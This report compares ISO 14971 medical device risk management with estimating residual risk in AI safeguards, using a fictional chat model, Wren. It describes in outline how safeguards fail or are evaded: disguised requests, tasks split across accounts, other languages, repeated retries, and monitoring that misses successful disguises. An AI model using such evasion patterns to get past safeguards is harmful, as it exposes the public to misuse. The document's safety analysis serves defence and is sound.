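# Medical device risk management as a model for documenting residual risk in AI safeguards

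## Medical device risk management and AI safeguards: the basic terms

Medical device risk management is the process manufacturers use to identify how a device could injure someone, reduce that risk, and record why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The main international standard is ISO 14971, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Regulators in the United States and independent assessors in the European Union examine manufacturers' evidence before the riskier devices go on sale.

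AI developers have a comparable problem. A model that helps a student understand a virus may also be able to help someone who wants to spread one, so developers add safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from an AI model, such as refusal training, classifiers that block content, account monitoring, or access limits. No safeguard works every time, so whoever releases the model accepts the risk that remains. They could in principle justify that decision as a device maker does, with evidence for each hazard, but it is an open question how much of the device makers' method would work for AI.

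ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the third and current edition of the standard, allows manufacturers to use its process for products that only some jurisdictions class as medical devices. This does not amount to an invitation to AI developers, but it suggests that the method does not depend on the product being medical. The standard also requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it does not specify an acceptable level. An AI developer who borrowed the procedure would therefore still have to decide how much risk to accept.

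### The ISO 14971 process

Van Vroonhoven, who led the international working group on ISO 14971, gives an account of the standard in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. European directives of the 1990s required manufacturers to analyse risks but gave them little help with later steps or with deciding when a remaining risk was acceptable. The first edition of ISO 14971, published in 2000, covered the whole process from planning to monitoring after sale. The third edition came out in December 2019, and ISO confirmed it in March 2025.

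Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients at a controlled rate, are a convenient example because they have had so many problems. In 2014 the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, reviewed recalls and reports of injuries and then issued guidance called *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, which lists dozens of hazards with their possible causes. One of these hazards is free flow, in which the drug runs into the patient unchecked, and it can illustrate the core terms of ISO 14971.

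| Term | Meaning | Free flow in an infusion pump |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage to people, property or the environment | The patient stops breathing after an overdose of a painkiller |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | Uncontrolled flow of the drug |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard | A valve has broken while the pump is connected, and the drug is running into the patient |
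| Risk | The combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm | How likely such an overdose is, taken together with how bad it would be |
| Risk control | A measure that reduces a risk or keeps it within a set level | A clamp that closes the tube when the flow is too fast |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after risk controls have been applied | The clamp may stick, and some patients may still get an overdose |

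Work starts with a risk management plan. Top management first sets a policy on acceptable risk, which has to take account of regulations, relevant standards, the state of the art and stakeholders' known concerns. The company uses that policy to set the plan's acceptance criteria, which are the rules for deciding which of the particular device's risks it may accept. Fixing these criteria in advance makes it harder for a team that has spent three years on a pump to set them just loose enough to accept whatever it has managed to achieve.

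Next, in risk analysis, the team writes down the intended use of the pump (which patients, which setting, whether nurses or the patients themselves will operate it) and the misuse it can reasonably foresee. This misuse can be deliberate, as when a patient at home tampers with the settings to change the dose. Van Vroonhoven writes that sabotage usually falls outside the analysis, but not always, because a manufacturer can reasonably foresee that hackers will break into a device. AI safeguards exist largely to stop people who are trying to get round them, so a risk analysis for AI would normally cover the deliberate attacks that one for a pump usually leaves out.

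The team then identifies the features of the pump that affect safety, and for each hazard it traces the sequences of events that could end in a hazardous situation, both in normal operation and with a fault. A valve breaks, the pump is hanging well above the needle, and gravity does the rest. One hazard can lead to several hazardous situations, and one situation to harms of different severity; the team has to treat these as separate risks. For each it estimates how severe the harm would be and how probable. It may split the probability in two:

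P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. With invented figures, if free flow occurred in one infusion in 100,000 and injured the patient one time in ten, the probability of injury would be one in a million per infusion. Many real files contain no such exact figures. *A Farewell to Harms* (Gorczyca, Arndt and colleagues, 2024), a paper on making these files machine-readable, notes that the "probabilities" are often just steps on a company's internal scale. The team must also consider harms less severe than the worst case, since a milder harm that happens often may carry more risk than a fatal one that rarely happens.

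In risk evaluation, the team compares these estimates with the acceptance criteria. Many teams use a chart of severity against probability, which marks each combination as negligible, unacceptable, or in between and needing further review. Van Vroonhoven warns against treating the chart as the criteria, because regulations and product standards also apply. If a risk meets the criteria, the team records it as residual risk; otherwise, risk control is mandatory.

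Manufacturers must consider risk controls in a fixed order of preference. The first choice is a design that makes the hazardous situation impossible, such as a reservoir too small to hold a dangerous dose. If no such design is feasible, they add protective measures, such as the clamp or an alarm. Information for safety, such as an instruction not to hang the pump far above the patient, comes last because it works only if someone reads and follows it.

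Each control needs two kinds of evidence. The first shows that the company has put the control in place, as when an inspector confirms that every pump leaving the factory has its clamp. The second, verification of effectiveness, shows that the control reduces the risk. For this, someone has to provoke free flow on a test bench and see whether the clamp stops the flow. The team must also check that the control introduces no new risks. Alarms are a familiar source of these. The FDA guidance lists nuisance alarms among the reasons users miss or ignore the warnings that matter.

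The manufacturer then estimates the risk again. If it is still too high and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may weigh the residual risk against the medical benefit, using data and published literature. If the benefit does not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer has to change the device, restrict its intended use (for example, by excluding vulnerable patients) or abandon the project.

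Gorczyca and colleagues work through an entry for an insulin pump that shows how detailed the resulting documents are. The entry describes a case in which the vibration alarm fails, the patient does not notice that something is wrong, too little insulin arrives, and the patient loses consciousness. It lists two measures against this, a recurring visual signal and an audible alarm that starts unless the patient acknowledges the other signals. For each measure, the entry cites documents showing how the manufacturer carried it out, and it ends with the probability and severity that remain. A complete file has an entry like this for every risk the team has identified.

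Risks that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable in total, so the team also evaluates the overall residual risk, meaning all the product's residual risks judged together. Van Vroonhoven explains that many small risks may add up to a large one, and that one control may guard against two independent risks, so its failure would expose people to both. Since 2019, manufacturers have had to judge the overall residual risk against the benefits of the intended use, using a method and criteria they set out in the plan. These criteria may differ from those for individual risks. Manufacturers must also tell users about any significant residual risk, so that nurses and patients know what can happen even when everyone follows instructions such as the warning about free flow.

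Before the pump goes on sale, the manufacturer reviews whether its staff have carried out the plan, whether the overall residual risk is acceptable, and whether there is a way to collect information about the pump in use. An authorized person signs the resulting report. The report goes into the risk management file, the set of records that links each hazard to its controls, their verification and the acceptance decision.

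Production and post-production activities continue for as long as the device is in use. The manufacturer must actively collect information about its own pump and similar ones rather than wait for complaints. A new hazard, a risk larger than estimated, a benefit smaller than expected or a safer competing technology can lead the team to review the risk management file, and sometimes to take action on pumps that hospitals already own.

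### Who checks the work

ISO 14971 leaves the manufacturer to judge whether risk is acceptable. The law on selling devices provides for outside review, which is stricter for devices that can do more damage. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes the American routes. Premarket approval (PMA) is for high-risk devices, whose makers must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently of any other product. The 510(k) route is for low- to moderate-risk devices that the manufacturer can show are substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a comparable device already legally on the market. De Novo classification is for low- to moderate-risk devices with no predicate. The lowest-risk products generally skip review before sale. The average 510(k) submission has more than doubled in length since 2009 and now exceeds 1,000 pages. Most infusion pumps take the 510(k)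 route, and for them the FDA also recommends a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

In the EU the reviewers are notified bodies, independent organisations that member states designate. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) counts 51 of them under the medical device regulation. The regulation sorts devices into four classes by risk: I, IIa, IIb and III. According to EUPATI's *Notified Bodies and Conformity assessment*, a training text for patients, devices in class IIa and above need a notified body's assessment, which typically includes a review of risk management files. The manufacturer may attach the CE mark and sell the device only after this assessment. The proposal would simplify these rules, whose costs the Commission considers often disproportionate,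 but would keep the notified bodies.

A device maker thus writes its file for a reviewer who can refuse to approve the product. Some people have proposed FDA-style approval for AI models, but a developer could adopt the ISO 14971 method before any law requires it.

Software already goes through these routes, sometimes with no hardware attached. FDA's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* gives the definition that international regulators agreed on, which is software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. A program on an ordinary hospital computer that checks brain scans for signs of stroke is SaMD, but the program that runs an infusion pump is not, because it is part of the pump. ISO 14971 covers both, and in June 2026 ISO (2026) added a technical specification on applying the standard to devices that use machine learning. The specification excludes large language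 models and generative AI, so developers of chat models have no official guidance of this kind, even for medical products.

### Safeguards on a general-purpose model

A pump performs one function, while a general-purpose model can draft contracts, write code and explain biochemistry. Much of the knowledge that makes the model useful to a biologist would also help someone planning an attack. Developers therefore use several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses.

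Refusal training uses harmful requests to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model reliably declines such requests. Written instructions included in every conversation can reinforce this behaviour. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks requests or replies. If they look dangerous, it may block the reply or switch the conversation to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this kind of switch for biology questions that trigger the safeguard. An update in August 2026 cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. The main aim was to avoid switching people who had ordinary questions, such as about their lab results. Account monitoring checks for patterns across many conversations and allows staff to warn or remove a user. Access limits restrict who can use the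 model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much the product depends on this stack. The two models have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. For a device maker, these would be two products with different intended uses, and each would need its own estimate of residual risk.

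A system card is a developer's report on what a model can do and how it behaved in tests before release. It accompanies a frontier safety framework, the developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold called CB-1 for models that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. A higher threshold, CB-2, is for models that could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its September model, Fable 5.1, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and gave it the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

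Developers also test versions of a model with no safeguards at all, which differs from device practice. Van Vroonhoven discourages manufacturers from estimating the risk of a device without a control that is always part of its design, since nobody will ever use the device in that state. But a user might in effect remove an AI model's safeguards by finding a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats them, so the developer needs to know how the model behaves without them.

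### What the published frameworks leave implicit

In October 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which compares the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, including ISO 14971. The paper finds that the developers' thresholds are "only implicitly connected to risk". A typical threshold describes a capability, or a catastrophe that the model might make possible, but not how probable the harm is or how the developer would estimate that probability. Aviation, by contrast, requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Without something comparable, it is hard to tell whether "high" represents the same amount of risk in cybersecurity as in biology, or whether two companies mean the same thing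 by it.

AI developers rely heavily on model evaluations, which measure what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues found it unclear how the scores translate into the likelihood and severity of real-world harm. In the terms of ISO 14971, the developers have studied the hazard but have not published a risk estimate.

AI developers' frameworks contain little explicit discussion of residual risk. Meta's includes an assessment of the risk that remains after mitigations, and Microsoft's includes a judgment of whether a model's benefits outweigh that risk. OpenAI is unusual in explaining how it will establish that its safeguards are sufficient. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards require developers to assess residual risk after mitigation and to state whether and how they weigh it against benefits.

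These findings come from public documents, and the researchers acknowledge that companies may do more internally. The frameworks also change quickly, and the thresholds in Anthropic's September 2026 system card already have different names from those in the comparison. The standards have weaknesses too. ISO reviews them only every five years, and the general ones are abstract. The frameworks include useful practices that those standards mostly lack, such as early indicators that trigger deeper testing and stress tests by outside parties. Still, the missing link between capability and risk is a serious problem for anyone who wants to borrow from ISO 14971, because its acceptance decision depends on an estimate of risk.

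### A fictional example

Suppose a company offers a chat model called Wren to the public, and anyone with an email address can open an account. People use Wren for homework, letters and code, and quite a few ask it about biology. The company is worried about one kind of serious misuse, in which somebody uses Wren's help to carry out a dangerous biological task and then injures other people. The task stays unspecified because the argument doesn't depend on it.

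The harm is the illness and death that would follow, and the hazard is Wren's ability to give useful help with the task. A hazardous situation exists once a person who intends harm has obtained that help, because other people are then exposed, even if they have not been harmed and may never be. This resembles free flow in a pump, where the drug is already running in and the patient may or may not be injured, except that a nurse can usually see the pump.

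Wren has three safeguards against this misuse, and each is a risk control in the sense of ISO 14971. The company has trained the model to refuse requests for help with the task. A classifier reads every request and reply and blocks those that appear to concern the task. Account monitoring searches each user's conversations over days and weeks for signs that the user is assembling the answer in pieces, and staff can close the account. The residual risk is the risk that remains with all three safeguards in operation, which the company has not yet quantified.

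It does know some of the ways the safeguards can fail. Wren may answer an unusually worded request that it would refuse if the wording were plain, and a disguised request may also get past the classifier. Account monitoring is delayed, so a user may get the answer before staff close the account.

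## Identifying hazards when a model can be used for almost anything

The ISO 14971 process depends on how well the team searches for hazards, because the team cannot control a risk it has not identified. A device maker starts the search from a description of the device's intended use. A company with a general-purpose model cannot describe the intended use narrowly enough to rule out many hazards, so this is the first point where the device makers' method might fail for AI.

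### From hazard to harm

ISO/TR 24971, ISO's technical report on applying the standard, illustrates the chain with an insulated wire under the cover of an electrical device. The hazard is electricity, which is present from the day the device leaves the factory and normally hurts nobody. A hazardous situation arises when the insulation cracks and falls off, and a user then switches the device on and removes the cover, leaving a live wire within reach. Harm occurs only if the user touches the wire, and can range from discomfort to death. The team records the events between the hazard and the harm to find where it could break the chain, for instance with a switch that cuts the power when the cover comes off.

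Diagnostic devices have a longer chain of events between hazard and harm. A blood analyser in a hospital laboratory can injure a patient without touching them, because a doctor acts on its results. ISO works through a case in which the analyser reports glucose levels that are too high. The table compares a version of that chain with one for Wren, the fictional chat model.

| Step | Blood glucose analyser | Wren |
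|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A falsely high glucose result | Wren's ability to give useful help with the dangerous biological task |
| First event | The manufacturer assigns a wrong value to a calibrator, the reference material that laboratories use to set up the analyser | Someone who intends harm opens an account and asks for help, and Wren refuses |
| Later events | A laboratory sets up its analyser with the calibrator, the analyser reads too high, and the laboratory's quality checks miss the error | The user disguises the request as something harmless, Wren answers, and the classifier lets the answer through |
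| Hazardous situation | A doctor receives the wrong result | The user has the answer |
| What happens next | The doctor believes the result and prescribes insulin that the patient does not need | Staff close the account two days later, but the user has saved the answer and carries out the task |
| Harm | The patient's blood sugar falls so low that the patient loses consciousness or dies | Other people fall ill, and some die |

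The team has some choice in which event to call the hazardous situation. For diagnostic devices, ISO suggests an event that exposes the patient to the hazard and that neither the manufacturer nor the laboratory can reasonably control. The doctor receiving the result fits this description, and so does Wren's user receiving the answer, since the company can't take it back. This choice also divides the work sensibly, because engineers who know the analyser can study the events before that point and doctors can study what follows. For Wren, the staff who run the safeguards would study the events before the user receives the answer, and biosecurity specialists would study what follows.

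An important difference between the two chains is that Wren's user sees the refusal and tries something else, whereas the wrong calibrator value does not change in response to the laboratory's quality checks.

Some of Wren's chains need no skill from the user. ISO describes systematic faults, errors that stay hidden until a particular combination of inputs or conditions occurs, and then cause a failure every time. One of its examples is a hepatitis test whose antibody does not detect some variants of the virus. A classifier trained mostly on English could miss requests in another language in the same way. Harm can also occur without a fault. A defibrillator gives an electric shock when it is working properly, and Wren may give a dangerous answer to a question that nobody at the company thought to label dangerous.

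### What intended use rules out

ISO defines intended use by the specifications, instructions and information the manufacturer provides. For the glucose analyser, the manufacturer would state which samples the machine accepts, which laboratory staff run it and what doctors use the results to decide. Each detail shortens the search for hazards. If the analyser accepts only blood serum, the team need not study how it performs on urine, except as a possible mistake. Regulators depend on the same statement when they grade medical software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the output contributes to the decision.

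The team also uses the statement to decide what to ask. ISO's guidance for diagnostic devices includes questions about whether a false result would look believable to the doctor and whether any other test could contradict it. A team can answer these for a glucose result because it knows who will read the result and why they ordered the test.

Wren's statement of intended use might say that it answers questions and helps the public with writing and code. Anyone with an email address could then use it, anywhere with an internet connection, for whatever purpose they choose. A policy forbidding weapons work does little to narrow the search for hazards, because ISO 14971 requires an analysis of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and the people the company is worried about will ignore the policy. Restricting access would help more. If the company offered a separate version only to vetted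 laboratories, it would at least know who the users were and what most of them wanted.

### Mistakes, misuse and sabotage

Device makers work with two standards that classify users' behaviour differently. ISO 14971 covers all risks from a device. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical devices* (2020), the current text of the usability standard IEC 62366-1, covers the risks that arise when people operate the device through its controls, displays and instructions.

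IEC 62366-1 first separates normal use from abnormal use. Normal use follows the instructions or, if the device has none, generally accepted practice. It includes use errors, such as when a patient trying to follow the instructions puts too little blood on a test strip. Normal use without a use error is correct use. A 2020 IEC amendment explains that use errors can often indicate flaws in the user interface's design.

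Abnormal use is a deliberate act, or a deliberate failure to act, that violates normal use. It must also be "beyond any further reasonable means of user interface-related risk control by the manufacturer". IEC's examples are reckless use, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information. The amendment replaced "intentional" with "deliberate" in this definition, perhaps because someone can intend an action and still be mistaken about it. A manufacturer can use the IEC process to identify risks from abnormal use, but not to assess or reduce them.

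ISO 14971 has no category called abnormal use, which is a term from IEC 62366-1. It refers instead to reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A note to the definition adds that this misuse can be intentional or unintentional, so the two categories overlap. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, explains that IEC 62366-1 assumes a good user, who forgets things or misunderstands the device, while ISO 14971 also covers a bad user, who knowingly ignores the instructions. The institute's example of abnormal use is a hospital technician who switches off a ventilator's alarms because they are distracting. If the manufacturer could have predicted this, it belongs in the ISO 14971 analysis.

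ISO's guidance gives the example of a device that is safe to use only once. The manufacturer prints a warning against reuse, and usability tests show that users understand it but that some will reuse the device anyway. Better wording will not stop them, so reuse counts as abnormal use and is no longer handled in the usability process. It is still foreseeable misuse, and the manufacturer may need a control outside the user interface. For syringes, the guidance suggests a design that makes the syringe destroy itself after one injection.

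A jailbreak is plainly deliberate and violates normal use, as IEC 62366-1's definition of abnormal use requires. The definition's condition about the user interface is harder to apply, because a chat model's interface is the conversation itself, and refusal training is arguably a control within it. On that reading, a jailbreak would be abnormal use only once the company had done everything reasonable to make Wren refuse. The classification matters little, though, because IEC notes that even when use is abnormal, the manufacturer must still consider controls outside the user interface, such as Wren's account monitoring.

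Under ISO 14971, deliberately trying to defeat a safeguard is foreseeable misuse. People often try to jailbreak public chat models, and the Johner Institute would count an action as foreseeable if it had happened even once. ISO's guidance also lists malicious acts among the foreseeable misuses of diagnostic devices, such as hijacking a device to alter its results. In another example, an attacker uses an open network port to change the dose on an infusion pump.

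The person who alters the pump's dose makes a device that somebody else depends on perform badly, whereas Wren's attacker is a user who wants Wren to perform well. For this hazard, a more accurate and helpful model is therefore more dangerous, which is seldom true of a glucose analyser.

It is also much easier to foresee that people will disguise their requests than to foresee each disguise. The Johner Institute distinguishes failing to anticipate something from dismissing it as unforeseeable, and Wren's team could respect that distinction by recording kinds of attack. For example, "The user splits the task across several accounts" is specific enough for testers to try in many variations, and the team doesn't need to have guessed the exact words.

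### Methods for finding hazards

ISO/TR 24971 describes several techniques for risk analysis, including failure mode and effects analysis, fault tree analysis, and the hazard and operability study. Manufacturers can combine them, since some do not identify hazardous situations and none covers the whole analysis. The report does not include System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method that has attracted AI researchers.

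Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from a system's parts. The team takes one component at a time, asks what happens if it fails in a particular way, and traces the effects to the next level of the system. For Wren, someone would ask what happens if the classifier is too slow to respond during a busy hour. If the request goes through unchecked, the team has found a serious weakness that is probably easy to fix. However, teams using FMEA generally consider a single fault at a time, and the method is poorly suited to redundancy, where one part backs up another. Wren's safeguards are meant to back each other up, so the team could easily miss a disguised request that gets past two of them at once.

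Fault tree analysis starts at the other end. The team puts an unwanted event at the top of a diagram, asks why it could happen, and repeats the question for each cause, joining the causes with AND or OR. With "a user who intends harm has the answer" at the top, one branch for Wren would read:

- Wren answers the request, AND
- the classifier lets the request and the answer through, AND
- staff do not close the account in time.

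Three things have to go wrong, but two of them may share a cause. When the team asks why Wren would answer and why the classifier would let the answer through, "the user disguised the request" may appear under both. Engineers call this a common cause, and finding such causes is one of the main uses of a fault tree. Another branch might show a route that avoids the classifier altogether, such as an internal test account. A fault tree cannot supply its own top event, and ISO describes it as mainly a way to analyse hazards that the team has identified by other techniques.

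In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team of specialists states how each part of the system should work and then applies guide words such as NO, MORE, PART OF and AS WELL AS to find deviations. Suppose Wren is designed so that the classifier reads every request and reply. NO suggests an outage. PART OF might lead someone to ask whether the classifier reads the whole of a very long conversation or only the latest messages, and AS WELL AS whether it also reads text inside an uploaded picture. These questions are useful and easy to forget. But HAZOP is based on the assumption that harm comes from deviations, so the team would not readily find a dangerous answer that Wren gives while everything is working as designed.

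System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for finding accidents in which every component does its job but the combination is unsafe. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) outlines its four steps. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback those controllers receive. Next, they look for unsafe control actions, and finally they work out scenarios in which those actions would cause a loss. A control action can be unsafe because a controller omits it, takes it when it should not, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late.

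In Wren's case, closing an account is a control action. Staff may fail to close one, close a legitimate researcher's by mistake, act too late, or let the user back in after an appeal. The analysts would then ask why staff might fail to act. Suppose the monitoring system flags accounts that the classifier has blocked several times. A user whose disguise works is never blocked, so staff never see the account. The most successful attackers therefore get the least attention, even though the classifier, the monitoring system and the staff all worked as designed.

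In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI system and identified possible causes of accidents that a less structured analysis might miss. Mylius recommends STPA as a complement to capability thresholds and model evaluations, or as a check on what they cover. He also observes that the leading AI companies do not describe in detail any structured way of finding hazards. Ziosi and colleagues likewise found that the companies' frameworks start from preset risks.

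*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools built around a language model that help engineers carry out safety analyses. The controllers in these tools include the model, a layer that validates its output, a gate that controls when a report can leave the system, and the engineer on call. This arrangement resembles a safeguard stack more closely than any medical device does. The hazards identified include an unlogged call to the model, a report released with unresolved errors, and a tampered description that steers the whole analysis. The paper turns each hazard into a safety constraint on the tool.

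Both studies show that STPA can produce specific, usable findings about AI systems. But a method that finds more hazards may still miss many, and neither study shows that a system built on such an analysis would have fewer accidents.

### ISO's guidance on machine learning

ISO/TS 24971-2, the June 2026 specification on machine learning, adds advice to the existing clauses of ISO 14971 without changing the process or adding requirements. It builds on AAMI TIR 34971, a 2023 report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, an American standards body. The final draft lists three ways AI devices differ from others: they learn from data, they may act with less human involvement, and even trained clinicians may be unable to tell how a device reached a conclusion.

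The testing and certification organisation NSF considers a table of hazards the most useful part, according to its review, *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). NSF reports that the table has 15 rows, each running from a hazard through a foreseeable sequence of events to a hazardous situation, a harm and possible controls. The table includes poor data, bias, users who trust the device too much, and overfitting, in which a model matches its training data so closely that it performs badly on new data. Several of these would apply to Wren's classifier. If the company trained it on blunt requests, it might have learned to recognise blunt wording and little else. Staff who trusted it too much might stop reading the conversations it had passed.

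The specification also defines six levels of autonomy, from manual support (Level 0) to full autonomy with continuous learning (Level 5). It treats continuous learning separately from planned retraining. Autonomy affects hazard identification because it can remove steps in the chain where a person could intervene. In the glucose example, a doctor might doubt a strange result and order another test. The doctor would lose that chance if the analyser sent its results straight to an insulin pump. Wren's chain would likewise have fewer such steps if Wren could run software and place orders by itself.

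NSF calls the exclusion of large language models and generative AI "conceptually leaky". The specification's definition of a machine learning model covers anything trained by an algorithm to make predictions from input data, including large language models. It is also unclear whether the exclusion applies to mixed cases, such as a language model restricted to answering "yes" or "no", or a generative model that only removes noise from scans. NSF concludes that manufacturers will have to decide for themselves which models are excluded and justify their decisions in their risk files.

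Wren's classifier would be one of these mixed cases if it were a medical device, since it may well be a small language model whose only outputs are "block" and "allow". NSF observes that the specification suits models with a limited range of outputs, definable correct answers, testable acceptance criteria and inputs that do not vary much. The classifier's outputs are limited, and specialists could agree on the correct answer for most requests, but its inputs can be anything a person types. NSF also finds that, even for the devices the guidance covers, it lists what to worry about but rarely explains how to measure it.

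### Whether the search works for a general-purpose model

The case for borrowing the device makers' search rests on three premises:

1. The developer can set bounds on how people will use the product.
2. Within those bounds, it can list the hazards well enough to control the serious ones.
3. It will notice the hazards it missed in time to do something about them.

The first premise is false of Wren as a whole. A defender of the method could reply that it should be applied to the safeguard, whose purpose is much narrower than the model's. The intended use of Wren's classifier might be to block requests and replies that would give useful help with one biological task on the company's public service. That is about as specific as the intended use of a glucose analyser, and it gives FMEA and HAZOP a definite function to analyse.

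The reply works for the safeguard, but it leaves two difficulties. First, the classifier has a narrow purpose, but it still has to handle every language, file type and roundabout phrasing that Wren understands. Second, a statement about one biological task does not cover other dangers, so the company could show that its classifier works well and still know very little about whether Wren is safe.

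Device makers have good reason to believe the second premise because they can consult injury reports for similar products, as the FDA did for infusion pumps. A list of Wren's hazards organised by use would never end, but the analysts might be able to finish one organised by type of harm by starting from a few severe outcomes and working backwards to the kinds of help that would make each possible.

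ISO's guidance on diagnostic devices gives this idea some support. Diagnostic tests detect conditions as different as pregnancy and HIV, yet the guidance groups the hazards to patients from their results under three headings: wrong results, late results, and wrong information accompanying a result. This works because the harm always comes from someone using a result. Most harm from Wren similarly comes from something Wren writes, so a developer could start with equally broad headings, such as dangerous help for someone who intends harm and false information for someone who relies on it.

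The broad headings are only a start. ISO then expects the manufacturer to state the size and direction of the error, which a chemist can do for glucose. "Dangerous help" must be described just as precisely for each outcome, by people who know what knowledge an attacker would lack. Such people exist for a few well-studied catastrophes, and the second premise seems reasonable there. It is much weaker for harms that nobody has yet connected with chat models. "Injury to people" includes the psychological injury of a lonely user who talks to Wren all day, but a team that started from biological weapons might never think of it, so a list that starts from harms can be finite and still incomplete.

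Much then depends on the third premise. ISO expects manufacturers to get better at anticipating misuse over a device's life, as people use it and report problems. When a pump causes an overdose, the patient is usually in a known place with the pump beside the bed. If Wren helped someone cause an outbreak, investigators might never connect it to Wren, and the person who could tell them would have strong reasons not to. The first case might also be catastrophic, whereas a pump maker can often correct a fault after a few injuries.

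Wren's company has an advantage over most pump makers because every conversation passes through its own computers, so it can learn without waiting for an injury. Usability engineers study what IEC's amendment calls a "close call", in which a user almost makes an error but recovers in time, and the company could study its own near misses in a similar way. If staff closed an account when the user had half of the answer, they could trace how the user got that far and look for the same pattern elsewhere. But near misses include only attempts that a safeguard eventually caught, and an attempt that succeeded completely may look like an ordinary biology question in the company's logs.

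## Estimating risk from software faults and deliberate attacks

Once a team has listed its hazardous situations, ISO 14971 requires it to estimate the risk from each one. For a pump's valve, the manufacturer can do this mostly by opening and closing a few hundred valves until they break. Wren, the fictional chat model, can't be tested this way because its safeguards are software, which does not wear out, and people trying to get past them try another approach when one fails. Device makers also deal with faulty software and attackers, and they have special rules for each.

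### Probability, severity and the risk matrix

The formula P = P1 × P2 is useful here because it separates two probabilities that require different evidence. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. For Wren, P1 is the probability that an attempt to get the dangerous answer succeeds, which the company can study by attacking its own safeguards. P2 is the probability that a person who has the answer goes on to injure others. The company cannot measure P2 by testing Wren, because it depends on that person's skill, materials and persistence, and on whether the police intervene.

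A contributor to *Probability of Occurrence*, a discussion on a forum for regulatory professionals, notes that P1 covers a whole sequence of events and is hard to estimate in practice. Teams usually record a single figure, although P1 should be a statistical distribution.

Severity usually goes on a scale with a few levels. In its 2016 guidance *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, the FDA suggests one from an earlier edition of ISO 14971:

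| Level | Result for the patient |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort |
| Minor | Temporary injury or impairment that needs no professional medical treatment |
| Serious | Injury or impairment that needs professional medical treatment |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or life-threatening injury |
| Catastrophic | Death |

This scale works for a device that treats one patient at a time. But its top level is a single death, so an outbreak that killed thousands would get the same rating as one fatal overdose. Wren's company would need more levels above it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-level matrix for AI risks, proposed by Wisakanto and colleagues, that goes up to global catastrophe and uses bands that span orders of magnitude.

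Risk matrices, which many teams use to chart severity against probability, are quick to use and easy to explain, but they can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose a company calls any probability below 1 in 1,000 a year "low" and anything from there up to 1 in 10 "medium", and gives the same severity level to any event that makes 1 to 99 people ill. Risk A has a probability of 1 in 500 a year and would make 2 people ill. Risk B has a probability of 1 in 2,000 a year and would make 90 people ill. The matrix ranks A above B because A has the same severity level and a higher probability. Yet the expected number of illnesses is 0.004 a year for A and 0.045 for B, so the team would start with the risk that is about eleven times smaller.

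Wide bands can also hide progress. A control that cut a probability from 1 in 11 to 1 in 900 would leave the risk in the "medium" band. And a team can make a risk look smaller by dividing it up. If it split "the user disguises the request", which has a probability of 1 in 500, into entries for ten equally likely disguises, each would have a probability of 1 in 5,000 and count as "low", although Wren would not have changed.

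Companies also define their own risk bands. Medical Device HQ's *Medical device software risk management and IEC 62304 terminology*, a guide for manufacturers, advises that every product can have its own risk matrix. A "medium" risk in one company's file may therefore be quite different from one in another's.

### Why software has no failure rate like a valve's

A valve has a failure rate because metal wears and individual valves differ slightly. Copies of a program are identical and do not age, so its faults are systematic, and how often it fails depends on how often users create the conditions that trigger them. The manufacturer rarely knows in advance how often that will happen, because if it knew the conditions, it would fix the fault.

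Wren is a language model that chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A tester could measure how often each happens, but that rate applies only to one wording, and an attacker can choose the wording and repeat it. If a request got through 20% of the time and each try were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

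IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical device software, replaces the missing failure rate with an assumption: "The probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1." Manufacturers apply this assumption when they assign software to safety class A, B or C according to how badly it could injure someone. They then consider what would happen after the failure, taking account of risk controls outside the software. A pump program that could order a tenfold overdose would belong in class C, the strictest, unless a control outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on the flow, would prevent the injury.

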